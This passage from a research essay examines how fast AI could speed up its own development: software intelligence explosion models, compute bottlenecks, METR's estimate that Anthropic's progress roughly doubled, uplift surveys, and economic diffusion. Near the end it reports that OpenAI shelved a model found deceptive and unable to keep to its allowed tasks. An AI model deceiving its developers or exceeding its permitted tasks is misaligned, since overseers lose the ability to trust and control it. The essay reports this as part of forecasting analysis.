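where *A* is software quality, *E* is research labour and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The new term, λ, measures how much extra labour helps when people or AIs work in parallel. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), which rises only if λ is greater than β, and *r* equals λ/β.

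The averages from historical data on three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times faster than at the start.

This calculation leaves out any limit on compute. The estimates of *r* for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of them extend below 1. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates may be too high, because they come from years when compute was growing quickly, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on the added compute.

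Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tries to correct for this. It starts from data on image recognition and adjusts the figure in steps:

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
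| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to design for | 1.7 |
| The easiest improvements are gone by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to 1, and most of the adjustments are judgements, so the model uses a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6. It gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation.

The model also depends on how large the first jump in speed would be. Forethought imagines a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times faster, which is 900 times as much labour. In interviews for *AI 2027*, researchers guessed that with a tenth of their computing power, their progress would be 40% slower. From answers like these and a few other methods, Forethought estimates that software progress would become between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

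The model's overall estimate is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, with about half of the progress coming from better software and half from more compute. Because the model holds compute fixed, making three years of progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

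This result depends heavily on the elasticity. Forethought assumed a value of 1, which Davidson has said is probably a bit too high. With the elasticity that Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing, and equal weights, software progress could never go more than 5.7 times faster. This would rule out Forethought's main forecast of six years of progress in one, unless better software also reduced the computing power that experiments need.

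Cunningham and colleagues instead test whether AI already helps research enough to sustain an acceleration. They estimate that a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They also estimate that research effort and software efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year, so a 1% increase in effort eventually gives about 1% more efficiency. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra ECI point must then raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

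Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with Anthropic's recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. Anthropic's staff survey reported a fourfold uplift, which works out to about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, even with a survey figure they think is too high. They expect the uplift per point to rise as models improve, but a compute bottleneck would push it back down.

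Many models of this feedback loop leave out experimental compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, acknowledges that it could be a bottleneck but leaves it to future research. Another simplification makes the models underestimate the speed of progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that they usually treat AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency. This accounts for a growing number of AI workers but not for their increasing intelligence, and smarter workers might get more out of each experiment.

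### Improvements that need bigger computers

In Forethought's table, *r* falls from 3 to 1.7 when researchers no longer get larger computers to design for. Newer research suggests this reduction may be too small.

An earlier study had found that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain by training small models with and without particular innovations and measuring how much computing power each one saved. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding estimates from other research brought the total to less than a factor of 100, far short of 22,000.

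Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs grow. The first was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend continues up to the scale of 2023's large training runs, the switch cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 350. The second change, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, cut it by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

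Measured algorithmic progress can continue even when nobody is inventing anything. As training runs grow, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases by about 63% a year, even if the transformer stays the same. If training runs stopped growing, that part of the measured progress would stop too.

A rough calculation suggests this could bring *r* below 1. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that about a decade of algorithmic progress brought a gain of perhaps 20-fold on very small training runs. That is 4.3 doublings, or 37% of the 11.7 doublings in the 3,360-fold gain at large scale. When Forethought adjusted *r* for fixed hardware, it kept 56% of the value. If 37% is right, that step lowers *r* from 3 to 1.1, and *r* is about 0.8 after the last step. Automated research would then slow down over time instead of accelerating.

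There are good reasons not to put much weight on that figure. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the results for 2023 are extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better training data themselves, and the period they studied ends before reasoning models appeared. Very small training runs are also an unfair comparison, because hardly anyone was trying to improve them.

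Cunningham and colleagues accept that much past progress depended on scale, but suggest that researchers may have concentrated on methods for bigger computers because bigger computers kept becoming available. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university researchers already do. This could work, but nobody knows how many such improvements are left to find.

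Some discoveries are also hard to recognise without large experiments. An innovation like the transformer can look modest in a small experiment. Some ideas might even make small models worse and large ones better, and an AI that could run only small experiments would discard them. However, Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that better prediction methods might ease the bottleneck.

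### How fast is the supply of chips growing?

All these models hold the stock of chips fixed, which simplifies the calculations but isn't realistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from the first half of 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, or doubling about every seven months.

In the production function, the ceiling rises in proportion to compute. If a company's experimental compute grew 3.3-fold in a year, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 would rise from 5.7 times today's pace to about 19 times. Some of that increase would be needed to find harder improvements, but a compute bottleneck would not halt AI research. Once AI labour was abundant, research effort would grow about as fast as the supply of chips. Software progress would jump at first. Since research effort has recently been tripling each year, progress would then gradually return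 to roughly its recent pace if the supply of chips kept growing at that rate.

AIs that do research need chips to run, so they compete with their own experiments for computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Still, research labour is unlikely to stay scarce for long. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and Chan and colleagues assume that a day of research takes about 500,000. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's models, OpenAI's chips could do the work of roughly 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

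The supply of chips could also grow more slowly than it has recently. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion have fallen through in three years. AI companies pay for their chips largely with investors' money, and slower revenue growth could make that money harder to raise.

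The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If they keep doing so while the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the number of frontier-sized experiments the world can run will fall by roughly 18 to 34% a year. Companies could stop making their final training runs bigger and give the chips to researchers instead, but that would free up little compute. If those runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, cancelling all of them would have left about 11% more compute for experiments.

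## How much is AI speeding up AI research already?

Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI for a large part of their research, so forecasters can check some of their guesses about bottlenecks against experience so far. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough attempt to do this.

Uplift is how much faster people work, while acceleration is how much faster a company's models improve. Acceleration is usually much smaller because progress also depends on chips. METR estimates that acceleration at Anthropic is about 2x and attributes it mainly to AI. Estimates of uplift at the leading companies in 2026 range from 1.3x to 12x.

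### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and together did the work of about 2.5 full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

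The data covered models that Anthropic never released. METR could place these on the same timeline as public models by using the day most Anthropic employees got access to them. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own scores.

METR's figure of 1.9 comes from those scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. It compares the pace of progress after October 2025 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. This means Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also took other evidence into account. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it, and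 METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic redacted most of that other evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. Publishing it might not settle the argument, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR depends on AI companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising the redactions could reduce that access.

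Anthropic's own statements don't suggest that it was trying to overstate the speedup. In the public version of a report released in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

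### How firm is the figure of 1.9?

METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index. Building such an index requires choosing how much harder one test is than another, and that choice stretches or compresses the top of the scale, where all the newest models are. METR's wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different ways of making this choice. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data can't rule out an acceleration close to zero or one much larger than METR's estimate.

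The result also depends on the starting point. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like a speedup. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would be a reason to trust Anthropic's own trend. If 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the extra speed, AI speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

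Progress may have sped up, or it may have only jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a line of models larger than its previous best, in spring 2026. The unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone, but progress may have both jumped and sped up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the data quite well. The rate of progress matters more for forecasting than the jump, because a company can't count on getting another jump every year.

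METR limits the claim to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. The tests in the index are also getting too easy for the best models. Even so, a doubling was more than most informed outsiders had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much of it is AI?

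METR's figure of 80% is a subjective guess. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when progress began to speed up, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. One researcher told METR that some ideas used to go untested because each took a day or two to code, and that staff now try far more of them with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

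METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Tadepalli, who largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later changed his mind, points out that METR didn't rule out faster growth in experimental compute. Using a model by Greenblatt, he estimates that if Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as its earlier trend implied, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

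Tadepalli thinks something like this almost certainly happened. When researchers become more productive, the company gains more from each extra chip it gives them, so it would be strange for the company to leave the growth of experimental compute unchanged. He expects faster compute growth to explain roughly as much of the acceleration as AI uplift does. This is a good argument about incentives, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much experimental compute it had.

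If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is also indirectly responsible for the speedup from those chips. For a forecast, it still makes sense to separate that speedup from AI's direct effect, because a company can improve its AI and copy it within weeks but has to wait for chips and pay for them.

Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind as evidence. Many people, including him, had stopped counting it among the leading companies, partly because they assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic were getting more research help from better internal models. Google's newest models then caught up on public benchmarks, although its data on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Google's progress would be odd if AI's help already decided which company advanced fastest. Tadepalli accepts that Google may still be behind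 on unreleased models.

### Why a doubling requires a much larger uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers there much more than twice as fast. Cotra works out how much faster in three steps.

1. A model's ability depends on training compute and on software, and researchers can speed up only the software. Suppose each normally contributes half of the growth. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. If software normally contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of the speedup.
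2. Software research needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and experimental compute stays on trend, labour has to speed up by the *square* of the increase in software progress. That gives an uplift of between 4 and 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. The human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses, the uplift would have to be about 10.

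Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring would have had the same effect. The figure is surprisingly close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

Cotra's warning about superintelligence within a year comes from letting this process continue. Better models speed up researchers more, and the researchers then produce the next improvement sooner. Suppose that every two years' worth of progress at the old pace doubles the speed of research. Starting from twice the old pace, the next doubling would take a little under nine months, the one after that just over four, and the one after that about two. The infinite series of doublings would take about 17 months. The mathematics is the same as in the superexponential time horizon curve, and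 the result is similarly sensitive to how much progress each doubling needs. If each needed 50% more than the last, perhaps because ideas were getting harder to find, the series would take almost three years. If each needed twice as much as the last, the doublings would stop getting shorter and progress would not run away.

METR's findings support only some of this extrapolation. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" there. Most of the speedup so far has come from AI helping people with their research, but the extrapolation requires AI to take over more and more of that research.

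### How much would researchers give up for their AI?

The figure of 12 comes from Slack polls in which Anthropic employees voted with emoji. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. In an earlier staff survey, from March 2026, the typical answer was 4.

It is hard to know what people mean when they report a productivity uplift from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict definition, called serial labour acceleration. Under this definition, an uplift of 4 means that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff work, without AI, four hours for every hour that passes, without tiring. The speedup has to cover meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. An employee who answers by clicking an emoji may instead be remembering a single task that would have taken all week by hand. Tadepalli wrote his review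 of METR's assessment in eight hours and thinks it would have taken him a full working week without AI. He could easily have reported an uplift of 5, though AI doesn't speed up most of his work that much.

Surveys like these have misled people before. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR let experienced open-source developers use AI on some coding jobs and not on others. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. That result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models do speed developers up, but that METR could no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part or held back work because they expected AI to help with it, so the trial missed many of the jobs where AI was most useful. Others ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on any one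 job hard to interpret.

In its review of a February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's staff survey on AI use, saying that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and it objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

Tadepalli asks what a reported uplift would be worth in staff or chips. He calculates that an uplift of 7 means Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experimental compute, than give up the best AI models. He finds this absurd and suspects that Anthropic's researchers would too.

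OpenAI put a similar question to its own researchers. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Tadepalli converts both answers into an uplift of about 1.3. His results match a simple formula of Greenblatt's:

research pace = *S*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *S* is the uplift and *C* is experimental compute as a share of what the team has now. A researcher who would give up 30% of the compute thinks that the AI just makes up for having 0.7 times as much. So

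*S*^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 = 1, which gives *S* = 0.7^(−0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.34.

The headcount calculation has to allow for diminishing returns, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Tadepalli's figures fit a team's speed growing with the square root of its size. Giving up 40% of the staff then corresponds to an uplift of 0.6^(−0.5), or about 1.29.

The table applies the same rules to other values. The last column shows how fast models would improve if software normally contributed two-thirds of progress and chip supply stayed on trend. It does not account for new ideas becoming harder to find.

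| Uplift | Compute worth giving up | Staff worth giving up | Overall progress (old pace = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 27% | 41% | 1.1 |
| 2.5 | 67% | 84% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 82% | 94% | 1.8 |
| 7 | 91% | 98% | 2.3 |
| 12 | 95% | 99.3% | 2.9 |

An uplift of 1.3 is far too small to explain a doubling. But OpenAI's question compares new AI with slightly older AI, so the answers exclude any help researchers already got from GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 made them 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, the full uplift is about 2. METR's baseline also ends in October 2025, before GPT-5.2 came out, so OpenAI's answers exclude some of the improvement METR measured. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher than 1.3.

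The absurd trade-offs are also somewhat less damaging to the high estimates than they look. Nobody has tested the square-root rule on a company that loses 98% of its researchers, and the remaining 2% could hardly run it. Someone who rejects that trade-off could therefore blame the rule and still believe in an uplift of 7. The compute trade-off is harder to dismiss, because it is easier to imagine a company running on a tenth of its chips. It would be useful if Anthropic asked its staff the same questions as OpenAI, with "no AI at all" as the alternative.

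### More code and more agents

AI companies can count code and agent activity without relying on people's opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

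METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out the research uplift from producing eight times as much code. He assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's working day. In the simplest model, the uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8, even if AI helps with nothing else.

Kwa's estimate of the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 under different assumptions about how easily code can replace other work, such as planning experiments. If code replaces that work poorly, researchers who code faster soon run into other bottlenecks and spend less of their day coding. To produce eight times as much code, they would have to code more than 20 times as fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code replaces that work well, they spend most of the day coding and need to code only about five times as fast to produce the same amount.

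Kwa thinks this is too high for several reasons. AI probably speeds up routine code more than the code that matters most, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same thing. Developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the interval ran from 1.2 to 2.6. If that applies at Anthropic, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold, and the uplift is about 2.

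Researchers use AI to write some code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing a diagram of a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. These are easy to make and somewhat useful, but eight of them aren't worth eight important experiments. Researchers may also write more code than they need because coding with AI is fun.

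Overall, Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents in mid-2026, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The figure could be too low, because the model leaves out any help AI gives outside coding. If AI made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the model's estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

By the formula above, even this uplift of 2.83 makes research only 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa uses this to explain why Anthropic could say in April that AI was well short of doubling its progress, even though its staff were producing so much more code.

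Kwa's estimate is much easier to reconcile with METR's assessment if Tadepalli is right about experimental compute. Under the table's assumptions, an overall acceleration of 1.9 requires an uplift of about 4.7 if experimental compute stayed on trend, but only 2.7 if Anthropic had twice that much. The growing difficulty of finding ideas would raise both uplift figures. Tadepalli's objection therefore reduces the share of the acceleration attributable to AI, but it also makes the acceleration more believable, because it no longer requires a sevenfold or tenfold uplift.

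OpenAI's counts have the same weakness as Anthropic's. In summer 2026 its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures how long the agents ran, not what they discovered. An agent that spends all night on a failed idea adds as much to the count as one that spends the night finding an improvement.

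OpenAI's November study tracks research experiments separately from lines of code, which is sensible because experiments are closer to what a company wants from its researchers. If the number of experiments per researcher rises along with the amount of code, AI is removing a real obstacle. If researchers write far more code but run about as many experiments as before, either the extra code is going into something less important or they are waiting for chips. Counting experiments can also miss progress, since a researcher might run the same number but choose them better.

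### What the doubling implies about compute bottlenecks

Many people treated METR's finding as evidence that full automation of AI research is closer. Whether progress would then keep accelerating is a separate question. Davidson (2026) tries to answer it in *Updates from METR report* by dividing the feedback loop into three stages: a better model provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces a better model.

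Davidson changed his mind most about how much labour a better model provides. Anthropic's models improved by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and this apparently added far more labour than he would have expected.

Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. This counts against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Davidson thinks this should change our views only slightly. More moderate views, in which limited compute caps progress at several times today's pace, are still plausible because Anthropic hasn't yet come near such a cap.

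Under the production function, a doubling rules out little. If AI alone raised overall progress by a factor of 1.7, as METR's guess of 80% implies, software progress must have risen by a factor of a little over 2. That is just above the ceiling of 2 for the tightest bottleneck considered earlier, but well below the ceiling of 4 for the next tightest. If experimental compute also doubled relative to its trend, even the tightest bottleneck is consistent with the doubling, because the ceiling rises with the supply of chips.

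METR's finding also can't show whether software would keep improving if training runs stopped growing. Anthropic's training compute kept growing at its usual rate, so its researchers could still benefit from methods that work only at larger scale. In a software intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips, researchers would lose that advantage.

Davidson became slightly more optimistic about the last stage, in which effort produces better models. If AI didn't cause some of the acceleration in late 2025, improvements may have been easier to find than he thought. A sceptic who denies that AI provided much labour therefore can't dismiss the whole finding. If progress sped up without more labour, the same effort must be producing more than before, which would also strengthen the feedback loop.

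Davidson himself mentions that other inputs, such as hiring or experimental compute, may have grown faster than usual, which is how Tadepalli explains the doubling. If that explanation is correct, the doubling is weaker evidence about every stage of the loop. Anthropic could largely answer the question by publishing how its staff and experimental compute grew between 2024 and 2026.

Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will accelerate, and says it may or may not. But he expects that fully automating AI research would make progress much faster than it is today, even if it never accelerated after that.

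## How long does AI take to spread through the economy?

METR's findings describe one company, whose staff build the tools they use. The third clock measures how long AI takes to spread to everyone else. The best-known argument that this will take decades is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but at a pace that people and organisations set.

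### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages:

1. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns those methods into products.
3. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product.
4. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require new laws, new habits and a different way of organising work.

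Invention can stall when researchers crowd around popular ideas, which is how they came to neglect neural networks for decades. Innovation takes longer than demonstrations suggest, because a product has to work nearly every time and much of the workplace knowledge it depends on exists only in employees' heads. Developers have to learn these things from real use, sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. Self-driving cars took over two decades because each round of learning had to be safe, whereas a program can master chess in hours by playing against itself. The last two stages can move only as fast as people and institutions change.

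Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument would hold even if AI sped up invention without limit, because most of AI's benefits and harms arise when people use it. They disagree with the AI Futures Project on this point. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would remove the limit on invention but leave most of the limits on later stages in place.

AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed about 50 applications in which organisations predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether they might commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on statistical methods that are decades old. These cases may overstate the delay for better products, though, since organisations have little reason to switch if newer methods predict such behaviour only slightly better than old ones.

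Their example from medicine shows why caution can be sensible. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the diagnosis in old records but couldn't help the tool warn doctors before they acted. Regulators add to the delay by checking for such failures. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses.

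### Electric motors in factories

Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David, who studied how American factories switched to electricity. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. According to Buteau's *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, by 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and 3% of homes had electric light. Factory electrification took roughly 40 years to reach the halfway mark. Productivity growth then rose by five percentage points in the decade from 1919 to 1929, and David found a link between that rise and the installation of electric motors.

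A steam engine drove all of a factory's machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Early adopters of electricity often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept everything else, which saved them little. The big gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the building around the flow of production. Workers also needed more freedom to make decisions, which meant new ways of hiring and training them. Firms had to work out these changes by trial and error.

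Steam was also slow to raise productivity. An IMF article (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains came only after 1830. Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much.

A study that Kapoor and Narayanan cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it helped with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were about 25% more productive in the hours when they used AI. If AI helped with 40% of all working hours and the gain per hour stayed the same, productivity would rise by about 10%.

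### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

David's 40 years include the time it took to build power stations, string wires and manufacture motors. AI reaches its customers over computers and networks they already have. oliviahelens therefore argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that smartphones and search engines, which took off within years, are better comparisons than the personal computer.

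Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, less than 1% of users used one on any given day. They accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Use of reasoning models also rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, which shows that some barriers can fall quickly. OpenAI could remove that barrier by changing its product, but it can't redesign a customer's business in the same way, and the redesign of factories is the part of David's history most likely to repeat.

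AI might help with the redesign. People had to reorganise their work around earlier machines, but *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the thesis, suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job. An AI that could learn a firm's procedures from its files and rewrite its old software would do some of the work that took factory owners decades. Bold firms could also speed up adoption by taking customers from cautious ones, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws.

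This reply is strongest for office work that a new company can organise from scratch, and weaker where the obstacle is outside any one firm's control. Kapoor and Narayanan point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also warn that competition can cancel out the gains from AI. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to produce more documents, for example, their clients may be no better off.

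Another reply is that even if diffusion is slow, a takeoff doesn't have to wait for it. A software intelligence explosion requires AI to spread only through a few companies that are unusually keen to use it. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Even so, no factory in David's history changed its methods that fast. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that misuse doesn't have to wait either, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to slowly adopt AI.

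They have become more interested in self-improving AI since 2025. In their guide, they argue that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of this kind.

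*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will look for early signs of one. In its first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues also treat bottlenecks as things people can change. For example, if clinical trials delay new medicines, they want to know how to make trials faster and more efficient. The length of the third clock therefore depends partly on policy, and evidence from past technologies isn't enough to determine it.

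### Does fast progress create its own obstacles?

In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Anton Leicht argues that the faster AI advances, the more resistance it meets, much as a body sweats when it overheats. He describes three sources of resistance.

One effect is strain inside the AI companies. In *AI 2027*, a start-up becomes a world-defining enterprise in less than two years. Such a company needs large departments for sales, law and customer support, and Leicht thinks managing them could ruin the culture that made it inventive. He considers this the weakest of the three effects.

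Customers also compete with researchers for chips, and companies largely determine the supply years in advance. If an agent works twice as long each time and people use it twice as often, it needs four times the computing power. Leicht doubts that falling prices can keep up with growth like that. A government that took over AI development would also have to divide its chips between using the best systems and improving them.

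The third source is political. Leicht contrasts the sudden automation of weaving, which provoked violent uprisings, with the automation of farming, which was slow enough for people to move and find other work. If AI threatened many jobs at once, politicians would gain by opposing it. Local opposition has already stopped some American data centres, and the polling centre AP-NORC titled its October 2026 report *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

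The past year is evidence against the first two effects, at least so far. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, and METR found that the company's models improved about twice as fast over roughly the same period. Serving far more customers evidently didn't slow its research. Chips were scarce enough that Anthropic blamed an operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, but the company could still get computing power by paying more. Leicht allows for this outcome, saying that readers who expect AI to speed up its own development may not find his model persuasive. The political effect is harder to judge, because AI has not yet caused the kind of job losses he expects to provoke it.

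Safety testing can also keep AI models from being released. OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether an AI behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

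OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A delay of a month or so hardly matters to a forecast that covers decades. But OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, and each more capable model could take longer to pass. The effect on the first two clocks depends on what a company does with the model during testing. If its researchers keep using it, testing delays public use but doesn't slow the company's own research.

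### Extrapolating AI's economic impact

Most short-horizon forecasts extrapolate from what AI can do. In 2025, Ege Erdil argued in an Epoch AI newsletter that revenue was a more reliable guide to when AI will automate all remote work, meaning all the jobs that people can do from home. His estimate has three steps:

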